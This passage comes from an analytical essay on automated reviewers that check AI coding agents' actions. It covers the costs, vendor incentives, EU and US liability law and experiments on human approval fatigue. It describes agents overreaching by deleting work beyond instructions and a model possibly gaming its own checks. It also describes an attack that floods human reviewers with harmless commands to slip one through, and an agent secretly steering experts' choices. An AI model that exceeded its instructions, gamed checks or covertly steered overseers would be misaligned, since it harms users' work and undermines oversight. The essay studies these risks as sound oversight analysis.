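The reviews cost $7.20 and the false blocks cost $2.88, for a total of about $10. The checks spare society an expected loss of $166. A vendor that bears 2% of losses avoids only $3.32 of its own, so it declines to build the checks if it has to pay the full $10.

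Now suppose the review also saves users from answering 720 approval prompts. If avoiding each prompt is worth 10 cents to a user, the total is $72. If the vendor can capture a tenth of that through higher prices or extra sales, it earns another $7.20. Its total gain is then $10.52, about 44 cents more than the cost, so it has a slight financial incentive to build the reviewer.

The table shows how far each input could move before the answer changed, with the others held constant. The column for society leaves out the value of saved prompts.

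| Input | Assumed value | Worthwhile for society if | Vendor builds, counting saved prompts, if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a review | 1 cent | below 23 cents | below 1.06 cents |
| False-block rate | 0.4% | below 22% | below 0.46% |
| Cost of a false block | $1 | below $55 | below $1.15 |
| Frequency of dangerous actions | 1 in 720 | above 1 in 12,000 | above 1 in 830 |
| Loss from a dangerous action | $200 | above $12 | above $173 |
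| Share caught | 83% | above 5% | above 72% |
| Vendor's share of losses | 2% | no effect | above 1.7% |
| Vendor's share of the value of saved prompts | 10% | no effect | above 9.4% |

Most of these assumptions could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing whether the check is worthwhile for society, but a 10% error in some of them could change the vendor's decision. Without the saved prompts, the vendor would build the check only if it bore about 6% of losses, or if a dangerous action cost more than about $600. Improving the reviewer would not be enough, because even one that caught every dangerous action would save the vendor only $4.

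Most of the vendor's gain therefore comes from convenience, so it has little reason to build a reviewer for customers who already use bypass mode. Those customers have the least protection, but they have few prompts left to avoid, and a reviewer would slow them down.

The vendor's 44-cent margin is also overstated, because it credits the reviewer with catching some dangerous actions that users would have caught themselves when prompted. If users would have caught more than about 11% of dangerous actions, the margin disappears. Society would still gain even if users would have caught all of them, because it would save $72 in interruptions at a cost of $34 in extra expected losses and $10 in review costs. But with a $2,000 loss, the extra expected losses would be $340, and attentive users would be the better choice. This supports Anthropic's advice that people review high-stakes production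 changes themselves.

Ten cents may be too low a value for an avoided prompt. It covers about six seconds of work at $60 an hour and leaves out approval fatigue. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this fatigue with 125 agent actions. The simulated person judged every action correctly up to a fixed capacity, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the person reviewed every action, compared with 42% when the person reviewed only 64% of actions. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation shows only that extra prompts could reduce safety.

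The example also leaves out the fixed cost of designing and testing the reviewer. If that cost were $5 million, society's net gain of about $156 per batch would repay it after roughly 32,000 batches, or 23 million reviews. Few employers would run that many alone, which is a good reason for a vendor to build the reviewer. But at 44 cents per batch, the vendor would need about 11 million batches to recover the $5 million.

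### Running costs and delay

A vendor can reduce running costs with a cheaper model, but the reviewer may then miss more. Trębacz and colleagues ran Auto-review on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting, even though they found more powerful models were better at detecting risk and judging the user's intent. A vendor that rents its model may also pay more per review than a company that runs its own.

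Checking can still take much less computation than doing the work. Two of the Auto-review researchers had earlier helped build a tool at OpenAI that comments on proposed code changes. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool found a large share of known serious bugs while using a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code. The test included only bugs that people had already confirmed, and finding a bug is a different task from judging whether a user authorised a deletion. But the result suggests that a useful reviewer need not double the cost of running an agent.

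The vendor could also charge for the reviewer. In the worked example, it saves customers and others about $163 in expected losses, so even at its full $10 cost it would be a bargain for customers who would otherwise bear most of those losses. Customers who still refuse to pay probably underestimate the risk or doubt that the reviewer works, which gives the vendor a reason to publish convincing tests.

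Delay matters more to some customers than to others. If each review took three seconds, 720 reviews would add 36 minutes of waiting. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that Auto-review is slower than giving the agent full access. But a user who would otherwise have to answer 720 prompts will probably find Auto-review faster, especially if the agent would have had to wait overnight for an answer.

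### When a finding is worth raising

False blocks could be a greater worry than running costs, because customers who lose patience may turn the reviewer off or change products. OpenAI faced a similar problem with its code-review tool, which can irritate programmers with mistaken comments. In the code-review article, Trębacz and colleagues say they want the tool to raise findings that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

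P(correct) is the probability that the finding is right, and P(incorrect) is the probability that it is wrong. Someone has to spend time checking it either way. Suppose checking costs $1 and a false alarm does another $1 of damage. A suspected bug that would cost $200 is worth raising if it has more than about a 1% chance of being real. A spelling mistake that would cost 50 cents isn't worth raising even if it is certain to be real, because checking the comment costs more than fixing the mistake saves. OpenAI gives a similar example of a typo in someone's personal research notebook.

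When the possible loss is large, the formula favours raising doubtful findings, so it does not always favour precision (the share of findings that are correct) over recall (the share of real problems found). OpenAI puts precision first because people bypass slow or noisy tools, which then can't protect them. The researchers accepted somewhat lower recall to earn programmers' trust, and only then tried to increase it.

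The same problem could arise with a reviewer that blocks actions. A stricter version of the reviewer in the worked example might catch 95% of dangerous actions but wrongly block 2% of harmless ones. If everyone used it, society's net gain would rise from $156 to $168 per batch. But if more than about 7% of customers turned it off and ran their agents without review, society would be better off with the original reviewer.

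But OpenAI's argument is weaker for blocked actions than for code comments. An agent can often respond to a false block by finding another approach, so nobody has to check the block. A miss is also more serious, because a deletion takes effect immediately, while later tests may find a bug that the tool overlooked. When OpenAI uses automated checks to train a model, it reverses its priorities and accepts more false alarms in order to catch as many mistakes as possible.

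### Rivals without checks

A vendor might also fear losing customers to a rival whose product is cheaper and faster because it has no reviewer. This concern is reasonable, since customers can see a difference in speed more easily than a difference in risk. But if the rival relies on approval prompts, its product will interrupt users more often. Anthropic and OpenAI have built reviewers despite competition, but both run their own models, and a vendor that rents a model might decide differently.

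Requiring every vendor to include a reviewer would remove the advantage of leaving one out, but it could also drive some vendors away. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers holding agents built for a specialised field to a higher standard of care than general-purpose ones, but warns that specialised work might then fall to companies with fewer resources and less safe products. Whether a reviewer requirement would have the same effect depends on how much reviewers cost. A small vendor could comply more easily if its model supplier also offered a reviewer.

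### Control, policy and privacy

Some users want to decide for themselves which actions an agent may take. A vendor can satisfy them by making the reviewer optional, but a developer who turns it off may put colleagues' work at risk as well as their own. *Delegation Rights* would make people responsible for knowingly overriding required warnings, which gives them a reason to be careful. That incentive is weaker if the possible loss is more than the person could pay, which Shavell calls the judgment-proof problem. In a company, the employer bears much of that loss, so it makes sense for the employer to decide whether developers can turn the reviewer off.

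Customers also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious one considered 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one considered 87 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Turan designed the reviewers to differ, so real employees might agree more often. Still, any single policy would probably be too strict for some customers and too lenient for others.

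That is a reason to let customers edit the policy, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, but not to leave out the reviewer. The customer knows whether losing a branch would cost $20 or $20,000, and writing a few rules takes much less work than building a reviewer. But many customers will never write any rules, so the vendor's default policy still matters.

Privacy is a weaker reason for a vendor to decline when it runs the agent's model, because it already receives the user's messages and the agent's commands and can review them on the same servers without sending them anywhere new. The concern is more serious if the vendor keeps the reviewed material to improve its reviewer, or sends it to another company's model. Customers that run the agent's model on their own machines may reject any reviewer that sends commands elsewhere. The vendor could offer them a reviewer that runs locally, though a smaller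 local model might miss more bad decisions.

### False reassurance

A reviewer can also make people less careful. In the code-review article, Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee. Posner says that workers' compensation, which pays employees for injuries at work, may similarly have increased the injury rate by making workers less careful. He was responding to Calabresi, who believed that it had greatly reduced accidents. More broadly, Posner criticizes Calabresi for drawing conclusions about how the law worked without studying its effects.

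In the worked example, over-reliance on the reviewer would have to be extreme to cancel its benefit. Suppose users had been stopping some dangerous actions with their own precautions, such as clear requests and protected branches, and abandoned all of them once they had a reviewer. Society would be worse off only if those precautions had been stopping more than about 78% of dangerous actions. Over-reliance is more dangerous where the reviewer doesn't check actions, such as inside Codex's sandbox. Users who stop backing up their project folder because they believe Auto-review protects it lose a useful precaution and gain nothing.

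OpenAI reports that fewer code changes have needed bug fixes since it introduced its code-review tool. This suggests that programmers haven't become careless enough to cancel the tool's benefit. But OpenAI gives no figures and describes no comparison group, so other improvements may explain the change.

### When a firm judges its own product

A vendor that reviews its own agent also decides how strict the reviewer should be. Its interests can differ from its customers' even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose an action has a probability p of causing a $200 loss, and blocking it by mistake would cost $1. It is better for society to block the action if

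p × $200 > (1 − p) × $1

which is true whenever p is above about 0.5%. A vendor that bears 2% of the loss but the whole cost of a false block compares p × $4 with (1 − p) × $1, so it blocks only if p is above 20%. It would allow an action with a one-in-ten chance of destroying a team's work.

The gap narrows if customers also bear most of the cost of false blocks. If the vendor bore only a tenth of that cost, its threshold would fall to about 2.4%. If it bore the same share of the costs of false blocks and misses, however small, it would choose the threshold that is best for society. The conflict is therefore worst for a vendor that loses many customers over false blocks but few over misses, which is likely when misses are hard to see.

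Other incentives affect the vendor's judgment. Each blocked action suggests to the customer that the vendor's agent has done something wrong. A vendor that charges for usage may earn more when the agent finishes its work, though it might also earn from the reviews. The vendor usually measures the miss rate itself and decides whether to publish it. There may also be a technical conflict. OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code, and it has no clean way to measure whether the model learns to game its own checks.

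One remedy is to let customers choose how strict the reviewer should be, since they suffer most of the harm when it misses a dangerous action. Trębacz and colleagues support this for code review, and let customers adjust the strictness through written instructions. But customers can't choose sensibly without reliable tests of how many more dangerous actions a lenient setting would miss, and a vendor has mixed incentives to provide those tests.

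### Buying the check from someone else

An outside supplier of checks would have no agent of its own to defend, and if it used a different model, it might catch errors that the vendor's model tends to overlook. It could also serve customers who use agents from several vendors and want one policy for all of them. Akerlof describes how merchants can profit by identifying and guaranteeing good products when buyers can't judge quality themselves. A supplier that could measure miss rates accurately might profit in the same way.

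However, the supplier would need access to each agent. It would need the user's messages to judge whether the user had asked for a deletion, so private conversations would go to another company. It would also have to connect to every agent separately and update those connections whenever a vendor changed its product. Each review might take longer because the data has to go to another service and back. In the worked example, even an extra ten cents per review would add $72 to the cost of a batch. Society would still gain overall, but a customer that underestimated the risk would probably not pay.

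An outside supplier may exaggerate the danger to sell more reviews, or block too little to avoid complaints. Customers will find its miss rate as hard to observe as the vendor's. Akerlof also warns that institutions that solve a hidden-quality problem can become powerful. If most companies relied on one or two reviewers, they would have little choice about the policy or the price.

Testing the vendor's reviewer, as Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs have done for Anthropic, would avoid some of these problems. The tester could use invented tasks, so it wouldn't need customers' conversations or delay anyone's work. But a tester that depends on a vendor for repeat business may hesitate to publish embarrassing results. Customers could pay for the tests instead, though each would prefer to read results that others had paid for. A large employer choosing an agent for thousands of developers, or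 an insurer covering many such employers, might have enough at stake to pay for the tests by itself.

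## What law and contracts say about who must supply the check

In Shavell's model, a vendor takes enough care only if it bears enough of the loss. Statutes, courts and the vendor's own contracts determine how much it bears. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for certain sensitive uses, and most coding agents fall outside them. Liability law covers more products, but it often does not compensate businesses for the kind of damage a coding agent does.

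### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act imposes heavy duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or border control. It divides these duties between the deployer and the provider, which develops a system and sells it under its own name. An agent vendor would normally be the provider.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the provision as amended to July 2026, the provider can build oversight measures into the system before selling it, "when technically feasible", or identify appropriate measures for the deployer to carry out. It can also do both.

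The provider of a high-risk agent must identify the oversight measures whether it builds them in or the deployer implements them, so it cannot leave the deployer to work out how to supervise the agent. It is less clear whether the provider must build in every feasible measure. The words "when technically feasible" suggest a preference for building them in, but the same provision lets a provider rely on the deployer's measures alone if they suit the system's risks and autonomy. Relying on the deployer alone would be hard to justify for an agent that issues hundreds of commands an hour.

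A built-in reviewer would not satisfy Article 14 by itself, because the oversight has to come from people. The provider must enable those people to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it safely. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A vendor that offered only approval prompts might fail this requirement if users approved them without reading them. A built-in reviewer could help by reducing the number of prompts so that a person has time to consider each one.

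The Act's preamble comes closer to describing a reviewer or a sandbox. Under *Recital 73*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, oversight should include, where appropriate, built-in operational constraints that the system itself cannot override. A sandbox fits this description if the agent can't start a copy of itself outside the sandbox. The recital limits only what the system can override, so it does not rule out a bypass mode that a person chooses.

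The European Commission's *Article 26*, in a copy from May 2026, requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

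These duties depend heavily on the provider's instructions. If the instructions for a recruitment agent require a person to approve every rejection, an employer that runs it in bypass mode breaches Article 26, even if it treats every applicant fairly. A vendor could try to shift the work to its customers by writing demanding instructions, but Article 14 allows only measures that are appropriate for the deployer. Asking one recruiter to check 5,000 rejections a day would probably not qualify.

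### Which agents are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Article 6*. It can be a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, or a safety component of one. It can also have a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*.

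An agent that cleans up code branches would normally fall outside both categories, while an agent that sifts job applications would usually be high-risk. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that do narrow procedural tasks or preparatory work. It never exempts a system that profiles people. A provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasoning before it sells the system.

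Many agents could do both high-risk and ordinary office work. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), whether such an agent counts as high-risk depends on how the vendor presents it. If a vendor markets an agent for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the agent's purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service would not help if the advertising showed the agent screening applicants. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. If the final guidelines keep this approach, Article 14 could apply to agents that their vendors consider ordinary office tools.

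According to Mondaq, human involvement does not affect an agent's classification under the draft, so adding a human check would not take the agent out of the category. The Commission would also assess linked agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, so a vendor could not avoid the rules by having one agent rank applicants and another reject them.

A customer can also take on the vendor's duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that an organisation can become a provider by creating an agent for a purpose such as sifting CVs. It would then have to design oversight for a model it probably cannot inspect. That would be much easier if the vendor had already built and documented a reviewer.

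None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards for complying with them were delayed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports one finished standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. A vendor designing a reviewer therefore currently has no official standard for how well the reviewer should work.

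The makers of general-purpose models are already subject to separate duties. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their safety practices after recent incidents. This puts some pressure on both companies, whatever their agents are used for, but not on a vendor that rents its model from another company.

From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus bars providers from marketing a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation's examples include content filters and guardrails that operate while the system is running. A customer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material. Legislators require vendors to build a check against this harm, but they have not done the same for deleted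 files.

Italy has gone further by making it an offence to omit safety or human-oversight measures that the law requires for high-risk AI. The offence has been in force since 30 September 2026 and applies only if the omission endangers life or safety, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*.

### When a missing check is a defect

The AI Act sets requirements that providers must meet before they sell a system, whereas product liability law compensates people after a product harms them. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product* (2026) explains that the directive treats software, including AI systems and cloud services,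 as a product. Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law, and Germany is well ahead of Spain, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

Liability under the Directive is strict, so an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the vendor was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) lists some factors that courts will consider, including a product's ability to keep learning, its connections to other products, its cybersecurity and the effect of updates.

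Nobody yet knows whether a court would find an agent defective because it had no reviewer. An injured customer could argue that overreach is a well-known failure, that people predictably tire of approval prompts, and that other vendors already ship reviewers. The vendor could reply that, under Article 7, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. It could also point to another safeguard, such as a sandbox. The customer's case would be strongest against an agent that could delete files and had no working safeguard.

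A weak reviewer could also be a defect. If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, Article 7 lists its failure to do so as a factor in deciding whether it is defective. A reviewer on its own fits that description, but a court might see it as one feature of an agent whose main purpose is to get work done. One miss would not prove a defect if customers should have expected some misses. People can reasonably expect less from a reviewer that the vendor openly describes as fallible, so the vendor's marketing matters.

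The vendor's responsibility continues after the sale. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. Article 11(2) removes that defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that can supply updates counts as having control. If a vendor loosens a default rule and its reviewer then lets the agent delete someone's files, the vendor could not escape liability by showing that the original rule would have stopped the deletion.

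A vendor can also defend itself by showing that the defect resulted from complying with the law, or that nobody could have discovered it given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The second defence is unlikely to help with prompt injection, which security researchers have known about for years. A court can also reduce the compensation if the injured person was at fault, for example by switching the reviewer off. But a hacker's part in the damage does not reduce the vendor's liability if the hacker exploited a vulnerability in the product.

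Most people could not prove a defect in an AI system without the vendor's records. Courts can order the vendor to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the vendor refuses. That evidence might include tests showing that the vendor knew how often its reviewer missed dangerous actions. This could discourage some vendors from testing, but a vendor without test results would struggle to show that its product was safe.

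However, the Directive would not help the team that lost its branches, because only natural persons can claim, and they cannot claim for the loss of data they used exclusively for professional purposes. A hobbyist whose agent deleted family photographs might have a claim. The Directive also does not cover lost money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, so it would not help someone whose agent spent too much. Wider EU rules are uncertain. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI.

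### Liability for protecting someone carelessly

American law may give vendors a reason not to build a reviewer. People generally have no duty to protect strangers, but someone who begins to protect another person may have to do it carefully. Many courts follow section 323 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a 1965 summary of the law by the American Law Institute. It covers anyone who provides a service, paid or unpaid, that they should recognise as necessary to protect another person or their property. If they don't take reasonable care, they are liable for the resulting physical harm if their carelessness increased the risk or the other person relied on the service. Section 324A applies a similar rule to harm to third parties, who might include the developer's colleagues.

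The Supreme Court applied this principle to a lighthouse in *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955). The Coast Guard had no duty to operate the lighthouse, but once it did and led sailors to rely on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working or warn them that it was out.

A vendor might conclude that it is legally safer not to build a check. The concern is reasonable, because a product such as auto mode invites users to rely on it. Someone who turns off approval prompts because a reviewer checks the agent's actions has given up a protection. If the reviewer then misses a deletion that the user would have caught, the user can argue that relying on the reviewer caused the loss.

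But the vendor is liable for the reviewer's mistake only if the vendor was careless in designing or running it. A vendor that tests its reviewer, fixes known gaps and states the reviewer's limits has a good defence. The harm must also be physical, and American courts have disagreed about whether lost data counts.

Even where the rule applies, building the reviewer could reduce the vendor's total liability. With the 83% catch rate assumed earlier, 17 of every 100 harmful actions would still get through. The vendor would pay more in total only if it were more than about six times as likely to have to pay for each of those 17 as for each of the 100 without a reviewer. That is plausible only if a vendor without a reviewer would rarely have to pay, so the argument against building one depends on that condition.

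American product liability law gives some reason to think that a vendor cannot leave the check to its customers. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. An injured user could point to tools already on sale that review an agent's decisions as evidence that a safer design was feasible. Warning users that the agent might delete files would not necessarily protect the vendor, because a warning doesn't excuse a design that the vendor could reasonably have made safer.

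A vendor also can't rely simply on what its rivals do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm after the crews, who had no working radios, missed weather warnings. A federal appeals court held the tugboat owners liable even though carrying radios was not yet standard practice. Shipping law has its own rules, but American courts in other fields also accept that a whole industry can be careless.

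The case for liability also has weak points. Courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product, though in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let claims over the design of the chatbot app Character.AI proceed. Product liability generally excludes purely financial losses, and a business's claim against its supplier usually depends on their contract. A vendor that sells only to businesses may therefore face little risk of liability for leaving the reviewer out.

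### What the vendors' contracts do

Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard business terms in force in 2025 made the customer responsible for evaluating the system's output and deciding when a person should review it. Both companies provided the service "as is", meaning without a promise that it would work correctly or safely. The terms also excluded liability for indirect losses such as lost profits, and generally capped each side's liability at the fees the customer had paid over twelve months.

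If an employer had paid $12,000 in fees over the year and an agent then deleted branches containing $100,000 of work, the employer could usually recover no more than $12,000. To recover anything, it would first have to show that the vendor had broken the contract or was otherwise liable, which is difficult when the vendor hasn't promised in the contract that the agent will stay within its instructions.

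Each company promised to indemnify customers, meaning to cover their legal costs and damages, but mainly against claims that the service infringed someone's intellectual property. The promise did not cover claims that an agent had deleted another company's files. Customers also had to indemnify the vendor against certain claims, including those arising from the customers' own data. OpenAI's terms also required customers to cover claims about applications they had built on its service, which could include a custom agent.

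These terms are hard to reconcile with the vendors' case against approval prompts. They left customers to bear most of the loss from routine commands, and the vendors have since encouraged customers to stop reading those commands.

JPMorgan leaves the losses from its AI agent with the client, according to ActuIA. For claims under the EU's Product Liability Directive, however, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person.

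### Singapore's division of duties

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, launched by the Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, is a voluntary framework written specifically for agents. It advises organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and equip users to act responsibly. It starts with the organisation that deploys the agent, which remains accountable even when other companies supply the model and tools. The AI Act puts more of the initial work on the provider.

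Under the framework, an organisation decides which actions need a person's approval. Irreversible actions, such as permanent deletion, are obvious candidates. The organisation should also agree with its suppliers on who is responsible for what, and users need to know what the agent can do and when to step in. In the branch example, the employer would decide that deletions on the shared server need approval, and the vendor would supply a product that can enforce that decision. The developer would need to know that the agent could reach the server.

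This division relies on the employer knowing enough about the agent to set the right limits. Under the framework, a small company that accepted the vendor's defaults would still be accountable.

### Building a reviewer while promising little

For most vendors, the safest response to these rules is probably to build a reviewer, keep it up to date and avoid promising too much. A reviewer reduces accidents and makes it harder for an injured person to argue that the vendor ignored a feasible safeguard. Modest claims about the reviewer lower the level of safety customers are entitled to expect and make it harder for them to show that they reasonably relied on the reviewer. A vendor that may have high-risk customers in the EU has reason to add controls for human supervisors before December 2027, since adding them to a finished product would be harder.

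These laws and contracts give the vendor little reason to make the reviewer good. None of the rules limits the share of bad decisions the reviewer can miss, and a court would usually examine the reviewer only after a serious loss. A mediocre reviewer with a candid warning might protect the vendor almost as well as an excellent one.

The pressure will be strongest for products sold to consumers in the EU, where contracts cannot remove strict liability. It is weakest for professional software development, the main use of Claude Code and Codex, because the losses fall mostly on businesses that have agreed to cap the vendor's liability. A large business could ask for more in its contract, such as independent test results, notice before the vendor loosens a default rule, and a higher cap for losses that the reviewer should have prevented.

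## Experiments on people as reviewers

A contract that leaves the customer to decide when a person should check an agent's output protects the customer only if that person stops the actions that should not run. Two experiments published in 2026 showed people approval prompts and counted how often they stopped such actions. Anthropic paid for one experiment and sells the reviewer that performed best in it. An independent researcher ran the other.

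### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and had them work in a coding environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command did not run.

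The testers stopped the command in 143 sessions (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). With this many sessions, chance could plausibly have moved either figure by about two percentage points, far less than the gap between them.

Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The other cells of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

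| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and auto mode to allow a command would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% with auto mode alone to 89.6%. To catch those six extra commands, 1,053 people would each have had to answer approval prompts for a full session. Even this small gain assumes that testers would have been as careful if they had known auto mode was checking too, and they might well have relaxed.

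The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They would have stopped about 16 if their catches had been unrelated to auto mode's, so people and the model tended to miss the same commands. Perhaps the most blatant commands were the easiest for both to catch.

However, the testers were working on assigned tasks, so they lacked the one advantage a user has over any other reviewer, which is knowing what they meant. The study measured whether people notice an obvious danger. A user who is paying attention might still catch a plausible-looking action that goes beyond what they wanted and that auto mode would allow.

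The catch rates also don't measure how often a reviewer blocks harmless commands. Anthropic published no false-block rate for this test, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode clearly doesn't block everything, since its false-block rate on Anthropic's own traffic was 0.4% in March. But that figure came from different commands and an earlier version, so readers can't combine it with the 89% to describe one reviewer.

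### How much of the failure is fatigue

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, a drop of roughly two-thirds. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is experimental evidence for approval fatigue.

But the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even before they had much chance to tire. If they had all stayed as alert as they were at the beginning, the overall catch rate would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%. A vendor that only reduced the number of prompts would still see people approve most dangerous commands. The testers may have trusted the agent, failed to understand the commands, or thought that a test environment contained nothing worth protecting.

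The decline may have causes other than fatigue. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start, and long sessions may have involved different work from short ones.

These results conflict with the assumptions in Turan's simulation, where a fresh reviewer judged every action correctly and a tired one was still right 20% of the time. Anthropic's testers started below that 20% minimum. Turan acknowledges that a perfect start is optimistic and that the model needs a study of real people. In the simulation, asking less often helped because it kept a reliable reviewer fresh. If a reviewer catches only 17% when fresh, asking less often preserves much less.

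Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious command among harmless ones to exhaust the reviewer before it arrives. When the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless commands were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it sent only 26%, the attack failed until the attacker added about 100 harmless commands. An attacker would hardly need the harmless commands against people like Anthropic's testers.

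### Whether careful experts would do better

Anthropic designed the study and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The participants were paid testers, and none were protecting their own code. A developer with a day's unsaved work in the folder has more reason to read a command than they did, so the study cannot show how well an alert specialist would review a high-stakes change.

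In the earlier worked example, a reviewer catches 83% of dangerous actions. If the loss from each action were raised to $2,000, a human specialist would be the better choice only if they caught more than about 86%. Someone checking two or three production changes a day might do that, but nobody has measured it.

Reviewing code carefully does not seem to make developers careful about commands. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. A command's effects may never appear in the code, so developers who rely on code review can miss them. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who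 knew of none.

Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also approve more actions, so the last result does not mean that learning about incidents makes people careless. The 61% would include a developer who approves requests to read files without checking them but studies every deletion, so it is not a miss rate. Wu and colleagues relied on volunteers' self-reports and did not aim for a representative sample.

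A randomised trial offers better evidence about experts, though on a different kind of decision. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical task. They estimated how much an advice programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end the programme. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news article, describes how the trial worked. The analysts faced four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. A hidden instruction told the agent to argue for a randomly chosen option. The agent had to stay honest about the data and give way if the data clearly contradicted its position.

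The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when 50% would have meant it had no influence. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, those who had stated a preference before the agent made its case changed their minds 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other option, but only 6% of the time when it agreed with them. Afterwards, 77% of the analysts used the agent's arguments to justify at least one choice, and only 15% credited the agent.

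These analysts weren't necessarily making mistakes. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian article about the trial, points out that following a sound argument for a reasonable option does not mean giving up one's own judgment. The agent was also instructed to persuade, which a coding agent normally is not. Its influence on the final recommendation was weaker. 54% of analysts recommended expansion when the agent favoured it, compared with 36% otherwise, and the effect on recommendations was not significant at the usual threshold in the main statistical model. KIberblick adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

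The agent may have helped the analysts, too. Mediafax reports that three of the 50 made serious errors of method, compared with six of 11 who worked without an agent. But those 11 had chosen to work without one and had less experience on average, so the comparison is weak evidence of the agent's effect.

The finding that matters for approval prompts is that an agent influences the judgment of the expert supervising it. By the time a prompt appears, the user may have spent an hour reading the agent's explanations. Anthropic can withhold those explanations from its classifier, but not from a user who has already read them.

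TecnoAndroid describes a series of experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, who gave 3,132 people difficult questions along with deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI. Accuracy fell to about a third of its level without the AI, while people's confidence nearly doubled. Raising the stakes by paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones barely reduced the effect. Losing a colleague's work would matter more to a developer than losing a small payment in a study, so these experiments are only weak evidence about developers.

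### When the reviewer hands the decision back

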